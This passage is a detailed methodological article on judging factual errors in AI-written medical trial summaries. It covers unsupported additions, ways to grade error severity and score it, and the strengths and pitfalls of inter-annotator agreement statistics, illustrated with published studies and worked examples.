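In the example of a certainty illusion, the summary understated the certainty of the evidence. A review had found moderate-certainty evidence that, for people with narrowed brain arteries, supplementing drug treatment with a procedure inside the artery raised the short-term risk of stroke and death. The summary called this evidence low-quality. The extra caution made a dangerous procedure look safer, so hedging every sentence can do harm.

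The specialists traced potential harm mainly to misinterpretation and missing information. They found none from attribute errors, though Tang and colleagues warn that the sample was too small to rule out such harm.

### Explanations that are not in the source

In ordinary summarisation, even true additions count as errors because they are not in the source, but plain-language summaries often need them. When GPT-4 summarised a trial on whiplash, it explained that whiplash is "an injury that happens if your head jerks hard". The abstract does not define the term because its intended readers did not need a definition, but many patients would.

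Human writers often add explanations that are not in the abstract. For *PLAINQAFACT*, You and Guo (2025) had annotators classify 2,740 sentences from 200 human-written plain-language summaries, mostly of Cochrane reviews. The annotators classed 44% of the sentences as explanations that went beyond simplifying the abstract, and 66% of those could not be checked against it. About 29% of all the sentences would therefore fail a strict comparison with the abstract, even though the researchers who did the reviews wrote them. The share may be lower in most summaries, because You and Guo chose the most readable ones they could find.

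An annotator who marked every addition as an error would thus penalise good writing. Joseph and colleagues had annotators first highlight any words that added to the abstract or modified it, then use their own medical knowledge to decide whether the addition was factual.

| Model | Summaries with at least one non-factual addition | Summaries with at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 7.0% | 8.7% |
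| GPT-4 | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| Llama-2 | 38.3% | 25.2% |

The paper's text describes the 31.3% as a share of GPT-4's additions, but its table defines it as a share of summaries. The table's definition fits the numbers better, since 36 of GPT-4's 115 summaries is 31.3%. GPT-4 was three times as likely to add something false as to contradict the abstract, so checking only for contradictions would have missed most of its faulty summaries. Alpaca's figures are low largely because of copying.

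Some non-factual additions were unsupported claims rather than explanations. In one study, investigators aimed to determine whether raloxifene, a drug for brittle bones, protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats. Llama-2 wrote that raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones". This presents the study's aim as its finding, so a sentence that made no claim becomes a moderate claim. It also omits that the study was in rats, so a patient with diabetes could take it as advice.

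In another case, an annotator labeled a statement "non-factual" while conceding that it was "technically true". In summarizing a trial of injections for arthritic knees, GPT-4 had added that morphine could help if "granny or grandpa" was in pain, which the annotator considered bad advice. A separate label for unsuitable advice would have kept this statement out of the count of false ones.

Whether something counts as an addition also depends on how much of the source the annotator sees. Tang and colleagues had specialists judge the reviewers' own conclusions against the rest of the abstract, and the proportion of fabricated errors was 28%, higher than for the models. Some of these "fabrications" were probably correct. One conclusion described the severity of the patients' narrowed arteries, which appeared in the full review but not in the abstract.

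### Checking additions against other sources

If the abstract doesn't show whether an addition is right, a checker needs other sources. PlainQAFact, an automatic method built by You and Guo, uses such sources. It first sorts the sentences of a summary into simplifications and explanations. For each sentence, it picks out key phrases and generates questions that those phrases answer. It then looks for answers to the same questions in the abstract and, for explanations, also in medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. The score is higher when the two sets of answers are more similar.

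The overall score is an average over all sentences:

(average for simplifications × number of simplifications + average for explanations × number of explanations) ÷ total number of sentences

A single average across simplifications and explanations can hide a bad explanation. If eight simplifications average 0.9 and two explanations average 0.4, the summary scores 0.8. Reporting the two averages separately would be better.

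Annotators can also use a textbook to check what a bronchodilator is, but not what happened in a particular trial. Of the 1,213 explanations in You and Guo's collection, 512 (42%) concerned methods or results, and 82 were definitions. An annotator would have to consult the full trial report to check an added sentence such as "nobody on drug A needed hospital treatment".

*Faithful by Design* shows that more recent models still add unsupported material, even when instructed not to. Its prompts prohibited information from outside the trial's registry record and told the models to acknowledge missing data. The mean score on unsupported claims was 1.55 out of 3, so at least 45% of the summaries must have got the lowest score, 1.

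The study's single annotator may have been unusually strict. The source records were also narrow, with seven fields each, such as the title, the treatments and the results. A well-established fact about how a drug works would count as unsupported if the record did not mention it. The category therefore includes both correct background and invented benefits. Annotators could separate them by first asking whether the added sentence is about medicine in general or about this trial. They could check general claims in a textbook, but claims about the trial need support from the trial's own records.

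## Grading how serious an error is

An error's kind (missing, underspecified or inaccurate) is separate from its severity, which is how much it matters to someone relying on the summary. An editor told only that a summary describes the intervention inaccurately doesn't know whether to fix a small slip or withdraw the summary. Each kind of error can be trivial or dangerous, as these examples from the drug A trial show.

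| Kind | Trivial | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | "Drug A lowered HbA1c by 0.6 percentage points." The comparator is missing, but most doctors would assume a placebo. | "10 mg of drug A daily lowered HbA1c more than placebo did." The population is missing, so a doctor might prescribe the drug for type 1 diabetes. |
| Underspecified | "Older adults" instead of "adults aged 60 or over" | "10 mg of drug A" without "daily", which a reader could take to mean 10 mg with every meal |
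| Inaccurate | "241 adults" instead of 240 | "100 mg of drug A daily" instead of 10 mg |

Error categories overlap when they mix the kind of error with its severity. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) classifies mistakes in models' answers to scholarly questions. The researchers at first had codes for misleading content, but dropped them because misleading a reader is a consequence of many different errors, not a kind of error.

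### The case for yes/no labels

Otmakhova and colleagues had annotators mark each aspect of a conclusion as correct or wrong, without grading how serious the errors were. They gave two reasons. The first is that yes/no decisions are easier and more objective. An annotator who sees "241 adults" in the summary and 240 in the source only has to notice that the numbers differ. The second is that evaluators of biomedical machine translation already worked this way.

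They also argued that "minor" errors are more dangerous in practice, because a doctor will probably spot a completely irrelevant answer but may miss a tiny mistake and apply the finding to the wrong patients or with too much confidence. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study in which ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' records, includes an example. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was moderate. Only one word was wrong and the sentence was still plausible, but a physician who believed it might have chosen the wrong treatment.

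Otmakhova and colleagues did not test whether doctors miss small errors more often, though it seems likely. Even if they do, the argument only counts against one way of grading. An error can be small because few words changed or because little harm would follow, and these often come apart. The harm to expect from an error is roughly:

chance that nobody notices it × harm if nobody notices it

Suppose a summary of the trial of drug A, a diabetes drug, described the participants as children with asthma. Believing this could do a lot of harm, but hardly any doctor would believe it. A dose of 100 mg adds only one zero to the correct dose, but it looks plausible, so doctors would probably miss the error, and the harm would be high. Doctors would almost never notice the error in "241 adults", but it would harm nobody. An annotator who graded by expected harm would therefore rate the wrong dose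 as the worst of the three.

### The case for grades

Yes/no labels don't help developers decide which errors to fix first. Under Otmakhova and colleagues' rule, a summary that leaves out the age range in the drug A trial has one error, in the population, and a summary that replaces drug A with metformin also has one error, in the intervention. If 20 summaries from one prompt left out the age range and 10 from another named the wrong drug, a developer who counted errors would choose the second prompt.

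Yes/no labels can also hide progress. Otmakhova and colleagues counted a conclusion as factually correct only if it passed on all three of PICO, direction and strength of claim. A developer who reduced the errors in every summary from three to one would see no improvement in that score.

Grades do ask more of annotators, who have to imagine what a reader might do with the summary. Experts often disagree about this.

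### Two systems with the same average

A grade is less useful if it combines the kind of error and its severity in one number. On the four-point scale that Joseph and colleagues used for FACTPICO, a vague description and a slightly wrong one both get a 3. A description that lacks a critical descriptor and one that is badly wrong both get a 2.

Suppose that two systems each summarise ten trials like the drug A trial. System X only omits details and system Y only misstates them. An annotator might rate their descriptions of the population like this:

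| Rating | Summaries from each system | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | "240 adults aged 60 or over with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease" | The same |
| 3 | 3 | "Older adults with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease" | "Adults aged 50 or over with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease" |
| 2 | 2 | "Older adults" | "Adults aged 60 or over with type 1 diabetes" |

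Both systems average (5 × 4 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 2) ÷ 10 = 3.3. Alpaca's real average for population in FACTPICO was also 3.30, which either pattern could have produced.

System X omits details and system Y gets them wrong, so they need different fixes and pose different risks. A doctor who reads "older adults" can see that the description is incomplete and look up the abstract, but "adults aged 60 or over with type 1 diabetes" looks complete, so the doctor has less reason to check it.

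The middle score in *Faithful by Design* has the same problem, since it covers both small omissions and imprecise statements.

### Severity as loss of meaning

Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, kept kind and severity apart. They studied simplified sentences from Wikipedia and news articles, and annotators gave each sentence three labels: one for inserted information, one for deleted information and one for substituted information. Deletions are omissions, and most harmful insertions and substitutions would count as inaccurate under the definitions used here. Each label had the same levels:

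- 0: no change or a trivial one
- 1: a nontrivial change that preserves the main idea
- 2: a change that does not preserve the main idea
- −1: gibberish

A sentence could therefore get a 2 for deletion and a 0 for substitution, and annotators never had to choose one label for a sentence with several faults.

Devaraj and colleagues also tried the scheme on ten paragraphs in which an older model had simplified the abstracts of Cochrane reviews.

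| Severity | Paragraphs, inserted content | Paragraphs, deleted content | Paragraphs, substituted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none or trivial | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 1: main idea preserved | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 2: main idea lost | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every paragraph had lost something nontrivial, but eight of the ten were labeled at the milder level of deletion. With a yes/no label, all ten would have failed. In one deletion, the model changed "amyotrophic lateral sclerosis patients" to "patients", so a reader could no longer tell which disease the trials were about. The sample is tiny and the only annotator was a linguistics student, so the results are more useful for illustrating the method than for estimating how often models make errors.

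Even with separate labels, identifying the kind of error isn't easy. In another paragraph, the model changed "no difference" in operating time to "not enough evidence" to determine whether there was one. In the main text of their paper, Devaraj and colleagues call this an insertion, but in the appendix they call it a substitution.

Devaraj and colleagues' definition of severity suits medicine poorly, because an error can preserve the main idea and still be dangerous. For example, "Drug A, at 100 mg a day, lowered HbA1c more than placebo did" keeps the idea that the drug works even if the dose is wrong. When they generated artificial errors to train an automatic checker, they rated both altered numbers and negated statements as level 1. By that rule, "drug A did not lower HbA1c" would be a level 1 error. They used the rule as a shortcut for producing training data and did not instruct annotators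 to follow it, but a medical scheme would need a different one.

### Severity as harm to a patient

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) grades errors by their possible effect on the patient. Doctors used an annotation platform called CREOLA to check notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of mock consultations. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out. Either error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

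| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note (450 notes) | 0.19 | 0.64 |

There were nine omissions for every hallucination, although the omission rate was only a little over twice the hallucination rate. The two rates are hard to compare because the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the much longer transcripts.

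Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is reasonable for any single error, since a hallucination was more than twice as likely as an omission to be major. But omissions were so common that they made up 77% of all major errors. A hospital that looked only for invented statements would miss most of the errors that could affect a patient's care.

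Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, found the same pattern in seven commercial products that write notes from recorded consultations. They used eight consultations performed by actors, and four doctors rated the severity of each error from 1 to 5. Only 5.3% of omissions averaged 4 or more, compared with 17.6% of factual inaccuracies and 18.8% of hallucinations. But omissions accounted for 60% of the errors at that level, because they made up 83.8% of all errors.

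Grades also helped Asgari and colleagues choose between prompts. One revised prompt led to fewer major and minor omissions but slightly more hallucinations. Most of these hallucinations were minor, so the change was probably worthwhile, but an ungraded count could not have shown this. The overall rates are less informative about GPT-4, because they combine methods of very different quality. When the model listed the facts in each transcript before writing the note, 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations, compared with one for the revised prompt. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the experiments started from the company's own prompts.

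Asgari and colleagues use "major" in two senses in their study. In the counts above, a major error is one that could change diagnosis or treatment. In a later risk assessment, they combined how often an error occurred with how much harm it could do. Their harm scale ran from "minor" to "catastrophic", and "major" on that scale covered outcomes such as the death of one patient.

### Turning grades into a score

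To compare products, Draper and colleagues converted the severity of each error, w, into points and added them up. They used both a linear score, w, and an exponential score, e^w − e, where e is about 2.718.

| Severity (w) | Linear score | Exponential score |
|---|---|---|
| 1: not relevant | 1 | 0 |
| 2: negligible | 2 | 4.67 |
| 3: somewhat relevant | 3 | 17.4 |
| 4: very relevant | 4 | 51.9 |
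| 5: fatal | 5 | 146 |

The choice between a linear and an exponential score can reverse the ranking of two products. If one product makes a single fatal error and another makes ten negligible ones, the first does better on the linear score (5 points against 20) but worse on the exponential score (146 points against about 47).

The exponential score is more sensible here because negligible errors don't add up to a death, however many there are. But the exact weights are an assumption, and nothing in the study establishes that a fatal error is as serious as 31 negligible ones. Researchers should publish the number of errors at each level so others can apply their own weights.

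*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 hospital visits, found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. But an average can also mask a few dangerous errors among many harmless ones.

### Grading whole texts and single facts

Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, had 12 physicians assess 840 machine-written texts. They used the physicians' judgements to test MedVAL, a method for training language models to check medical text. The physicians sorted errors into ten named kinds and an "other" category. Three of the kinds are omissions:

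- A **missing claim** is a claim in the source that the text leaves out.
- A **missing comparison** is a comparison over time that the text leaves out, for example whether a shadow on a lung scan has grown.
- **Missing context** is detail that a reader needs to interpret a claim.

The second of these categories would be easy to misapply to trials. A missing placebo group would probably count as missing context, since it is not a missing comparison in this sense.

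The physicians were told to record an error only if it affected clinical understanding, decisions or safety. This saves time and keeps trivial differences out of the data. It also makes severity part of the definition of an error, so nobody can later count the trivial errors or apply a lower threshold. The instruction may not have worked perfectly, because texts the physicians graded as "no risk" still averaged 0.14 errors each.

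The physicians graded the risk of each text as a whole on four levels, from level 1 (no expert review needed) to level 4 (rewriting needed). This grade helps a hospital decide whether to use a text. It is less helpful to a developer, because if a level 4 text contains both an invented claim and a missing one, the grade doesn't show which was dangerous. The counts of each kind of error also don't show how often models make such errors, because Aali and colleagues prompted models to include errors in many of the texts.

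Researchers can grade omissions by rating each fact in the source before anyone writes a summary. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) does this for clinical notes, using two automated graders to rate each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. An omission is then as serious as the fact the note leaves out. Of 613 facts, 166 were critical, 393 supporting and only 54 peripheral, so the scale did little to identify details that a writer could safely drop.

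The method would suit trial abstracts, where experts could agree in advance that the participants' kidney disease is a critical fact. It works less well for inaccuracies, because their severity also depends on what replaces the correct fact. For example, changing the dose of drug A from 10 mg to 11 mg is much less serious than changing it to 100 mg.

### What to record about each error

Apart from the ten Cochrane paragraphs, the schemes that grade kind and severity separately were mostly tested on consultation notes, radiology reports and other clinical documents, so their error rates don't apply to trial summaries and their definitions of severity need adapting. A doctor grading an error in a consultation note can ask whether it would change that patient's treatment. But a trial summary may have thousands of readers with different needs, so annotators need to know which reader to imagine.

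A usable record of an error in a trial summary could look like this:

| Field | Example of an inaccuracy | Example of an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the summary | "100 mg of drug A daily" | "Older adults with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease" |
| Words in the abstract | "10 mg of drug A daily" | "Adults aged 60 or over with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease" |
| Element | Intervention | Population |
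| Kind | Inaccurate | Underspecified |
| Intended reader | Doctor | Patient |
| Severity | Major | Minor |
| Reason for the grade | A doctor could prescribe ten times the dose tested and would have no cause to suspect a mistake | A 58-year-old might think the trial included people of their age, but would still need a doctor to prescribe the drug |
| Correction | "10 mg" | "Aged 60 or over" |

If an element is missing, the first field stays empty and the words from the abstract are the only evidence of the error. Annotators should choose the kind of error before its severity, so that they aren't tempted to call a false statement "underspecified" just because it is harmless. They should also record trivial errors, because a researcher can exclude them later but can't recover unrecorded ones.

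## Measuring agreement between annotators

Two doctors who check the same summary may record different errors. One might call "older adults with diabetes" underspecified because it omits that the participants also had kidney disease, while the other accepts it. If doctors often disagree like this, the number of errors depends on who did the checking, and a developer comparing two models may mistake a difference between doctors for a difference between the models. Researchers therefore have at least two people label some of the same summaries independently and calculate how much they agree.

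High agreement suggests that different people can apply the categories in the same way. It doesn't show that their labels are right, because annotators can share a mistake. For example, two annotators who didn't know that the drug nedocromil is not a corticosteroid could both label "inhaled corticosteroids" as too broad a description of it rather than a false one. Similarly, if the guidelines told annotators to ignore doses, they would all leave wrong doses unmarked.

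For this reason, *MAPLE* (2026), a dataset for summarising trials one aspect at a time, had its annotations reviewed independently. Its agreement figures also show that disagreement isn't always the annotators' fault. Two annotators chose the source sentences relevant to each of 16 aspects of a trial, and their average kappa was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was at least 0.93 for blinding, funding and registration, but only 0.44 for the comparator. The paper attributes this to trials of combined treatments, in which it can be unclear where the intervention ends and the comparator begins. Trained readers who disagree about the comparator in the source are unlikely to agree on whether a summary describes it accurately.

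### Four ways to score the same labels

Suppose annotators A and B each decide whether 100 PICO elements are underspecified.

| | B: underspecified | B: not underspecified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: underspecified | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A: not underspecified | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Raw agreement, written pₒ, is the share of elements that both annotators labelled the same way. Here, pₒ = (2 + 90) ÷ 100 = 0.92.

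That sounds impressive, but two people who labelled at random would also agree on many elements. Three other statistics correct for this by estimating the agreement to expect from chance, pₑ:

(pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

They differ only in how they estimate chance agreement. Let K be the number of categories, aₖ and bₖ the shares of elements that annotators A and B put in category k, and πₖ the average of aₖ and bₖ.

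- **Cohen's kappa** assumes that each annotator guesses at their own rate. A and B both said "underspecified" 6% of the time, so random guesses at those rates would match on 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887 of the elements.
- **Randolph's free-marginal kappa** assumes that a guessing annotator picks every category equally often. With two categories, guesses would match half the time.
- **Gwet's AC1** assumes that annotators guess only on the difficult elements, and that there are few of those when nearly all the labels are the same. Its estimate here is 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113.

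| Statistic | Chance agreement, pₑ | Value of pₑ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | None | – | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | Sum of aₖ × bₖ over all categories | 0.887 | 0.29 |
| Randolph's kappa | 1 ÷ K | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Sum of πₖ × (1 − πₖ) over all categories, ÷ (K − 1) | 0.113 | 0.91 |

The same 200 judgements therefore look poor by one statistic and excellent by another.

### Why rare errors pull the statistics apart

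The gap arises because the label "underspecified" is rare. Cohen's estimate of chance agreement is so high that observed agreement can exceed it by at most 0.113, and the eight disagreements reduce that margin by 0.08. As a label becomes rarer, Cohen's estimate approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0, while Randolph's stays at 0.5. The gap disappears when both labels are equally common. If both annotators had labeled 46 elements "underspecified" and 46 "not", and each had labeled four more "underspecified" that the other had not, raw agreement would still be 0.92, but all three corrected statistics would be 0.84.

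When errors are rare, a high AC1 or Randolph's kappa is weak evidence that annotators can find them. Suppose B lost interest and marked nothing as underspecified, while A still marked six elements. Raw agreement would rise to 0.94, Randolph's kappa to 0.88 and AC1 to 0.94. Cohen's kappa would fall to 0, which is a more sensible result, but it is unstable when so few elements are marked. If B had also marked one more of A's six elements in the original example, Cohen's kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42.

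Researchers should therefore also report agreement on the error class alone:

2 × (elements both marked) ÷ (elements A marked + elements B marked)

In the example, this is 2 × 2 ÷ (6 + 6) = 0.33, so when one annotator called an element underspecified, the other agreed a third of the time. The same calculation for elements that were not underspecified gives 0.96. This measure is the same as the F1 score, which researchers often use to test classifiers.

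Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, report a real case much like this one. Two clinicians checked 228 sentences from AI summaries of hospital stays for hallucinations. One marked 12 sentences and the other marked 6, but only 4 were the same. Their agreement, measured by F1, was 0.98 on supported sentences but 0.44 on hallucinations, and Cohen's kappa was 0.42. By the formula above, AC1 would have been 0.95. A reader who saw only the 0.98 or the 0.95 would not guess that the clinicians disagreed about 10 of the 14 sentences that either had marked. Bedi and colleagues call agreement on the error class "more informative", and published the counts so readers can calculate other statistics.

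AC1 is popular for data in which most labels are "correct". *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) used it when doctors checked facts that language models had extracted from hospital discharge summaries, because the many correct extractions inflate raw agreement. AC1 subtracts very little for chance when errors are rare, so the correction made almost no difference. For patients' medical histories, raw agreement was 90.4% and AC1 was 90.1%.

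The unit of annotation mattered far more in that study. Two doctors agreed on about 90% of the individual items in the medical histories, but they agreed on every item for only 56% of patients. Trial summaries are likely to show a similar gap, because annotators who usually agree on each PICO element will agree less often on every element in a summary.

### Groups of annotators

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups by calculating, for each element, the share of annotator pairs who agree. For example, if two of three annotators call an element underspecified and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees. Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement as the sum of πₖ², where πₖ is the share of all the group's labels that fall in category k, while Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own rates.

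Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works when some judgements are missing, so a study can have many annotators who each label only part of the data. Researchers can also choose how much each kind of disagreement counts, for instance by treating ratings of 4 and 3 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 4 and 1.

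In the worked example, Fleiss' kappa and alpha are both 0.29, the same as Cohen's kappa, and they are just as sensitive to rare categories. In *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (2024), clinicians gave real discharge summaries average scores above 4 on every measure, but Fleiss' kappa was below zero on some measures. Kappa treated the scores as unordered labels, so a 4 and a 5 counted as complete disagreement. The researchers also reported the averages because kappa does not fully capture ordered scores.

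### Published figures

| Study | What annotators judged | Statistic and result | Annotators | Items | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaib and colleagues | Summaries of trials | Cohen's kappa, average: 0.59 | 3 | 100 trials | Six for each PICO element |
| Joseph and colleagues | PICO elements in plain-language summaries | Randolph's kappa: population 0.56, intervention 0.80, comparator 0.73, outcome 0.60 | 2 | 15 summaries | Four ratings and "N/A" |
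| Otmakhova and colleagues | Whether PICO matches the reviewers' conclusion | Raw agreement: 87%; AC1: 0.80; Fleiss' kappa: 0.66 | 6 | 40 conclusions | Two |
| Wang and colleagues | How well each element matches the reviewers' conclusion | Cohen's kappa: population 0.33, intervention 0.60, outcome 0.24 | 2 | 70 conclusions | Four |
| You and Guo | Whether a sentence simplifies or explains | Cohen's kappa: 0.43 | 2 for each summary | 2,740 sentences | Two |
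| *PERCS* | Type of error in each sentence | Krippendorff's alpha: 0.986 to 0.998 | 2 | 420 sentences | 11 types of error |

It is tempting to rank these studies from 0.24 up to 0.998, but the order would mean very little.

The statistics are not interchangeable, even within one study. Otmakhova and colleagues report both 0.80 and 0.66 for PICO. The gap comes partly from the formulas and partly from which annotators are compared. The AC1 figure averages the main annotator's agreement with each of five others, whereas Fleiss' kappa covers all six and so includes disagreements among the five.

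Kappa also depends on how common each label is. About 44% of the sentences that You and Guo studied were explanations, a fairly even split. If both annotators used the label at about that rate, a kappa of 0.43 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 72%. The annotators in the worked example agreed on 92% of elements but had a lower kappa, 0.29. You and Guo's annotators were not looking for errors, so their agreement is weak evidence of how well people can spot a wrong dose.

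Combining categories can raise agreement even when annotators are no more careful. Otmakhova and colleagues' annotators agreed with the main annotator on 87% of PICO judgements, 83% of those on direction and 84% of those on strength of claim, but on 94% of judgements about whether a conclusion passed on all three. The combined figure is higher because fewer than one in ten conclusions passed, and annotators can agree that a conclusion fails while disagreeing about why. If one faults only the population and another faults only the strength of claim, they disagree on two categories but agree on the overall result.

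Researchers can even differ in how they count the categories for Randolph's kappa. Joseph and colleagues report a kappa of 0.56 for population, which is consistent with agreement on 10 of 15 summaries and four categories. Their value for intervention, 0.80, is consistent with agreement on 13 summaries, but only with three categories. They apparently counted only the ratings that their annotators used for each element. The effect is small here, since four categories would have given 0.82 for intervention, but it means that the two values use different corrections for chance.

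Small samples make agreement estimates much less certain. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), clinicians judged the factuality of 972 statements written by language models, and alpha was 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.64. With 15 summaries, changing a single rating shifts Randolph's kappa by almost 0.1, so the gap in FactPICO between 0.56 for population and 0.60 for outcome is too small to show that either is harder to judge.

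The 2025 study argues that comparisons between models remain reliable despite moderate agreement, because each clinician assessed every model's answer to a given question. This is reasonable if a strict clinician is equally strict with every model. The argument would fail if, for instance, one clinician objected to vagueness and another to invented details, and one model was vaguer than the others.

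The agreement figure for Shaib and colleagues is an average, so agreement on any one question could have been very low. The undefined label "underspecified" is the most likely to have caused disagreement, but this can't be confirmed from an average.

Some agreement scores cover only the text that both annotators flagged. Joseph and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 for whether added information was correct, higher than for any PICO element, but this covers only the 48 spans that both annotators had already marked as additions. If one annotator overlooked a false addition, that span was excluded and the miss did not lower the kappa. Agreement on whether a sentence contained an addition at all was lower, at 0.65. Because an annotator has to notice a false addition before judging it, 0.86 overstates how consistently the two would find such errors in a new summary.

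### Disagreements between neighbouring grades

The lowest figures in the table come from Wang and colleagues, who tested whether automatic scores rank summarisation systems the way people do. Each annotator compared a machine-written conclusion with the conclusion of the Cochrane review it was meant to match. They marked whether the two agreed on population, intervention and outcome, answering "yes", "partially" or "no" for each, or "N/A" if the generated text did not mention it. They also recorded the direction and strength of the claim in each text. Both annotators had undergraduate training in biomedicine, and they labelled the same 70 pairs.

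| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Population matches | 56% | 0.33 |
| Intervention matches | 77% | 0.60 |
| Outcome matches | 36% | 0.24 |
| Direction, reviewers' conclusion | 90% | 0.85 |
| Direction, generated conclusion | 90% | 0.78 |
| Strength of claim, reviewers' conclusion | 54% | 0.30 |
| Strength of claim, generated conclusion | 90% | 0.77 |

The annotators agreed much more on the strength of the models' claims than on the strength of the reviewers' claims. One possible reason is that the models' wording was repetitive. One stock phrase about insufficient evidence appeared in 65% of one system's conclusions, and such phrases are easy to classify. The sample may also have contributed, because 60 of the 70 pairs came from ten reviews, each summarised by six systems. Annotators who disagreed about one reviewer's conclusion could therefore have repeated the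 disagreement six times.

Wang and colleagues write that most disagreements were between similar answers, such as "yes" and "partially". They tested this by treating those two answers as one.

| Element | Raw agreement | After merging "yes" and "partially" | Share of disagreements removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 56% | 64% | 18% |
| Intervention | 77% | 90% | 57% |
| Outcome | 36% | 44% | 13% |

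The explanation fits the intervention well but not the other two elements, where most of the disagreements remained. Many of those could still have been between adjacent ratings, with one annotator choosing "partially" and the other "no", but the published figures are not enough to tell.

For the outcome, raw agreement of 0.36 and a kappa of 0.24 imply chance agreement of about 0.16. Chance agreement would have been at least 0.25 if both annotators had used the four answers in the same proportions, so they must have used them in different proportions, perhaps because one was stricter about what counts as the same outcome. This is a different problem from occasional carelessness, and adding more annotators with the same instructions would not fix it.

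Ordinary kappa counts "yes" against "partially" as just as bad as "yes" against "no". Weighted kappa penalises disagreements according to their size:

1 − (sum of wᵢⱼ × oᵢⱼ) ÷ (sum of wᵢⱼ × eᵢⱼ)

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of items to which A gave grade i and B gave grade j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The weight wᵢⱼ is 0 when the grades match and grows with the distance between them. With linear weights, a two-step disagreement counts twice as much as a one-step disagreement.

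Suppose two annotators each answer "yes" for 40 summaries, "partially" for 30 and "no" for 30, and agree on 60 of the 100. Cohen's kappa is 0.39 regardless of how they disagree on the other 40, although the type of disagreement matters to anyone using the labels. Linearly weighted kappa is 0.56 if every disagreement is between neighbouring answers, but 0.11 if every disagreement is between "yes" and "no". Squaring the distances would raise the 0.56 to 0.71.

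Weights make sense only when the answers have an order. The four ratings on Joseph and colleagues' scale have one, although "N/A" falls outside it. In Shaib and colleagues' survey, "underspecified" is neither above nor below "somewhat inaccurate", so any weight between them would be arbitrary.

Weighted kappa is lower when one annotator consistently gives higher scores than the other. In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (2020), a medically trained annotator and a doctor on the research team rated how factual machine-written evidence summaries were. Linearly weighted kappa was 0.54 in a pilot based on ten reviews, but only 0.04 on a later set, where the doctor's scores were 1.62 points higher on average. The most common disagreement concerned reviews that found no reliable evidence but hinted at a small benefit. The researchers had not decided how much to penalise a summary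 that reported the lack of evidence but omitted the hint, and using a different statistic would not have resolved this.

### What the near-perfect figure for PERCS measures

In *PERCS*, two physicians labelled 420 sentences from 40 summaries. Alpha was 0.992 overall and ranged from 0.986 to 0.998, which would be extraordinarily high agreement for a task that involves telling apart errors such as omission, misinterpretation and overstatement.

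Training may explain part of it. The physicians had practiced on 32 summaries over two rounds and agreed on how to use the labels. But training seldom has so large an effect on new material. In *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), three doctors judged what trials had found. Their alpha rose from 0.58 to 0.84 when they reconsidered the same questions after feedback, but it was 0.75 on new questions.

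The figures are also hard to reconcile with the description of the task. The highest alpha, 0.998, is for 106 sentences from summaries written for researchers outside medicine. If each sentence had one label and all disagreements counted equally, alpha would be exactly 1 with no disagreements. A single disagreement would make observed disagreement 1 ÷ 106, or 0.0094. Disagreement expected by chance cannot exceed 1, so alpha could then be at most about 0.991. Under these assumptions, 0.998 is therefore impossible.

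The researchers may have allowed several labels per sentence and given credit for partial matches, or calculated alpha over units smaller than a sentence. They don't say which, or how many of the 420 sentences contained an error. Without those details, 0.998 is not good evidence that two physicians would find the same errors and label them the same way. Counts of the errors each physician marked, and of those both marked, would be much easier to interpret.

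In the same project, after the physicians had corrected the summaries, two readers rated the faithfulness of 50 of those written for laypeople on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 5.0 and alpha was reported as 1.0. An average of 5.0 means that both readers gave every summary full marks, so there was no variation for estimating chance agreement. The formula for alpha then divides zero by zero, which makes alpha strictly undefined. The readers agreed completely, but their ratings do not show whether either reader would have noticed an unfaithful summary.

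## Making annotators more consistent

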